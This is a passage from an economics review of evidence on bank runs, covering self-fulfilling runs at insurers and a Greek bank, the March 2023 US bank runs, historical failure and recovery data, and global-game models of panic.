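Complementarity also varies with the dates on which investors may withdraw their money. Before the financial crisis, American life insurers sold securities to institutions, which could decline to extend them on certain dates. A holder has more to fear from the others if many of them can leave before she next can. The insurers had set the dates in advance, so news during the crisis could not have changed them.

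Foley-Fisher, Narajabad and Verani (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Runs*, combined this variation with a dynamic model to study an $18 billion run on the insurers, which began in 2007. They concluded that self-fulfilling expectations amplified at least 40 per cent of the run, or about $7 billion. The 2015 version made a stronger claim, attributing 40 per cent of the run to such expectations. The estimate depends on the assumption that insurers with different schedules did not differ in other ways that mattered to investors in the summer of 2007. It concerns professional investors in a specialised market, so household depositors may behave differently.

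*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Artavanis, Paravisini and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to individual depositors at a large Greek bank. It examines time deposits, which pay less if the owner withdraws before a fixed date. During political crises, Greek depositors feared events that could reduce the value of their savings. A deposit that matures before such an event is not exposed to the event itself, so if its owner pays a penalty to withdraw even earlier, she probably fears that other depositors will withdraw first.

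When a shock doubled the short-term cost of insuring Greek government bonds against default, withdrawals quadrupled. Artavanis and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the increase to fundamentals and the rest to strategic complementarity. If the two effects add up, withdrawals would have tripled even if no depositor had feared that others would withdraw. Some depositors would have needed an annual return of more than 50 per cent to leave their money in the bank.

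An earlier version describes the deposits as insured, which makes the strategic part surprising. But the insurance depended on the government's ability to pay, and depositors may also have expected limits on withdrawals. One bank in a country close to default is an unusual case, so the split between one third and two thirds may not hold elsewhere.

In *Dynamic Debt Runs and Financial Fragility*, Schroth, Suarez and Taylor (2014) estimated a complete model of the 2007 run on asset-backed commercial paper, a kind of short-term debt secured on loans. They found that runs were very sensitive to leverage and to the value and liquidity of the assets, and less sensitive to the mismatch between short-term debts and long-term assets. Like a global game, the model has a run threshold, but all lenders see the fundamental, and the threshold is unique because their loans fall due at different times. The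 estimates therefore contain no information about the precision of private signals.

### The runs of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank lost more than $40 billion in deposits on 9 March 2023 and expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. Many of the depositors were technology companies that shared investors, and Sverchkov and Wang report that many venture capitalists told their companies to withdraw in the first hours of the run. Signature Bank and Silvergate Bank, which suffered runs the same month, also had closely connected customers, in fields such as law, property and cryptocurrency.

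The banks that failed had lost heavily on long-term securities as interest rates rose, and these losses had pushed them towards insolvency, according to Correia, Luck and Verner's 2026 review of bank failures. Losses alone do not explain why depositors ran on these banks and not on others. In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Jiang and colleagues (2023) estimated that about one American bank in ten had larger unrecognised losses than Silicon Valley Bank, but only one in a hundred relied more on uninsured deposits.

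This combination fits a model in which losses lower θ and uninsured deposits raise the run threshold. But it also fits a simpler account, because an uninsured depositor has a reason to react to bad news even if nobody else does.

Payments between banks provide better evidence, because they show withdrawals as they happen. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) uses them to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023, many more than failed. A few large depositors accounted for most of the outflows. The banks that suffered runs tended to have weak balance sheets, but many equally weak banks did not suffer runs. The banks with runs were more likely to have publicly traded shares, which Cipriani and colleagues take as a sign of coordination. Every depositor can see a falling share price and can expect others to see it. This inference depends on how well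 balance sheets measure the fundamentals, since banks that looked alike on paper may have differed in ways that depositors knew about.

Social media also spread information that people knew others were reading. Cookson and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, found that the more Twitter users had discussed a bank before the crisis, the further its share price fell during it. The effect was stronger at banks with large losses and many uninsured deposits. During the crisis, negative posts came just before further falls, especially those by members of the start-up community. However, shareholders may sell because they expect a run, so falling prices do not prove that the posts caused withdrawals. The evidence also cannot show whether posts mattered because they contained news about the banks or because they made that news common knowledge.

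### Weak banks before the run

Most American depositors had no insurance before 1934, so historical records allow a different test. *Failing Banks* (2025), by Correia, Luck and Verner, covers national banks from 1863 to 1941 and commercial banks from 1959 to 2024. Failing banks typically had falling profits and capital and relied increasingly on expensive funding. A bank in the worst 5 per cent for both insolvency risk and reliance on such funding had a more than one-in-four chance of failing within three years.

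Runs were common at failing banks before deposit insurance. The average failing bank then lost 14 per cent of its deposits just before it closed, compared with about 2 per cent in recent decades. Yet banks that failed after a run had been deteriorating just as much as those that failed without one. Government examiners named a run or a shortage of cash as the cause in fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures.

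A panic run can destroy a weak but solvent bank, so the weakness of these banks does not prove that they were insolvent. Correia and colleagues therefore looked at how much creditors eventually recovered. In failures with large withdrawals, the banks' assets covered 72 per cent of their debts on average, which suggests that most of these banks could not have repaid everyone even without a run.

But closing a bank may reduce the value of its assets. If closure destroys 20 per cent of that value, a bank that repays 80 per cent of its debts would have been solvent had it stayed open. The table shows how the conclusion depends on this assumption. The first two rows are Correia and colleagues' estimates, and the last is a rough extension using their data on recoveries.

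| Share of value that closing the bank destroys | Share of failures caused by a run on a solvent bank |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 30% | about 33% |

Correia and colleagues regard even 20 per cent as extreme, because officials collected the assets over several years and avoided hurried sales. Their July 2026 presentation gives a slightly lower range of 7 to 20 per cent. Under either range, panic runs could have caused some failures, but not most.

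Using low recoveries as evidence of insolvency may understate the role of panic in a general crisis. If the forced bond sales that Friedman and Schwartz described made a bank insolvent, the bank counts as fundamentally insolvent in the table, even though panic elsewhere caused its losses. Correia and colleagues find that more banks failed at the height of the Depression than the banks' earlier condition would predict, which is consistent with panic spreading in this way.

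Friedman and Schwartz's best-known example, the Bank of United States, is less convincing. Later historians found that it had grown very fast, lent heavily against property as prices fell, and hidden its weakness through fraud. Examiners knew of these problems well before it failed.

### Does this contradict the run threshold?

The finding that failing banks were weak beforehand is consistent with a global game, which predicts runs only below a threshold, but it counts against the idea that sunspots often destroy healthy banks. In the earlier example based on Rochet and Vives's formula, illiquidity caused nearly two thirds of failures. The American record, including the recovery data, suggests a much narrower band between insolvency and the run threshold, at least for runs that ended in failure.

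Runs that banks survived are harder to explain with a global game. Correia and colleagues found that 52 per cent of the 3,984 runs they studied did not end in failure. After a run, a bank in the weakest tenth had a 59 per cent chance of failing, while the strongest banks seldom failed. In a global game with almost no noise, patient depositors all withdraw if the bank is below the threshold and all stay if it is above.

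More noise explains some of these cases. In the rollover game with c = 0.7 and a noise of 0.1, the run threshold is 0.70. A bank with θ = 0.80 survives but still loses 32 per cent of its lenders. At θ = 0.90 it loses only 7 per cent, so independent errors cannot explain large runs on very strong banks. Those runs require an error that many depositors share, such as a false report in a newspaper.

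Correia and colleagues identified 53 runs on national banks that newspapers blamed on false information or confusion. Only 11 per cent ended in failure, and the banks that failed turned out to have hidden losses. The sample is small, and newspapers may have been more willing to call a rumour false if the bank survived. Still, these runs are the closest historical equivalent of runs without bad fundamentals, and they did little lasting damage.

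Strong banks also had defences that the simplest models leave out. They borrowed from other banks, raised new capital, or stopped paying out while examiners checked their books. Banks temporarily suspended payments in 28 per cent of the runs they survived. An example from the review's model shows why borrowing matters. Suppose a bank has 100 in deposits, 10 in cash and 100 in loans, and closing it would destroy a quarter of the loans' value. If depositors know θ exactly, a run can destroy the bank while it is solvent if θ is between 0.90 and 1.20. If other banks will lend it up to 90 per cent of what its loans are worth, the upper limit falls to 1.00.

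The long decline of many failing banks is a more serious difficulty. If depositors received precise signals and acted on them, they would leave as soon as θ fell below the threshold, not years later. Correia and colleagues infer that depositors are often "sleepy" and react only to prominent news. The formula θ\* = μc is one way to include this. A bank made vulnerable by weak assets can survive while few depositors pay attention, then suffer a run and fail when more of them do, even without further losses.

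Bank failures also don't capture all the harm from panic. At banks that survived a run, deposits and loans fell by about 7 per cent of the banks' earlier assets, and the effect lasted for more than four years, though it was small at strong banks. The estimates from life insurers and the Greek bank measure the share of withdrawals due to fear that others would withdraw, while those from recoveries measure the share of failures due to runs on solvent banks. Both sets of estimates can be right, because this fear can increase withdrawals at a bank that would have failed anyway or at one that survives.

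### What a test of Knightian uncertainty would need

None of these studies separates Knightian uncertainty from ordinary noise. Investors who fled money market funds in 2008 may not have known how accurate their information was, but they also had bad news, and the data don't measure either one. Sverchkov and Wang use "ambiguous" for regulators' statements that people interpret with larger errors of a known size, which is ordinary noise. Disagreement among analysts is a poor measure of Knightian uncertainty, because forecasts can differ widely even if each analyst knows exactly how reliable hers is.

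A useful study would need to follow individual depositors and ask them for the lowest and highest chance of bank failure they consider possible, as well as their best guess. It would also need an event that changed their doubt about the quality of information without changing the information itself. For example, a supervisor might tell depositors in some regions before others how often its bank ratings had been wrong. The ratings would be no more accurate, but depositors in the first regions would know how far to trust them.

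Ui's model suggests that when the public news about a bank is good, fewer depositors should run if they know that their signals are poor than if they know that their signals are of middling quality, but more should run if they do not know how good their signals are. Comparing the three groups would therefore separate the effect of poor signals from the effect of unknown signal quality by direction as well as size.

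The published errors might still reveal that the ratings were better or worse than depositors had assumed. Researchers would have to survey depositors' beliefs before and after publication, and compare people whose best guess stayed the same while their range narrowed. Even then, withdrawals could fall because depositors changed their expectations of what others would do. The survey would need to ask about those expectations too, since Ui's effect works partly through doubt about other people's signals.
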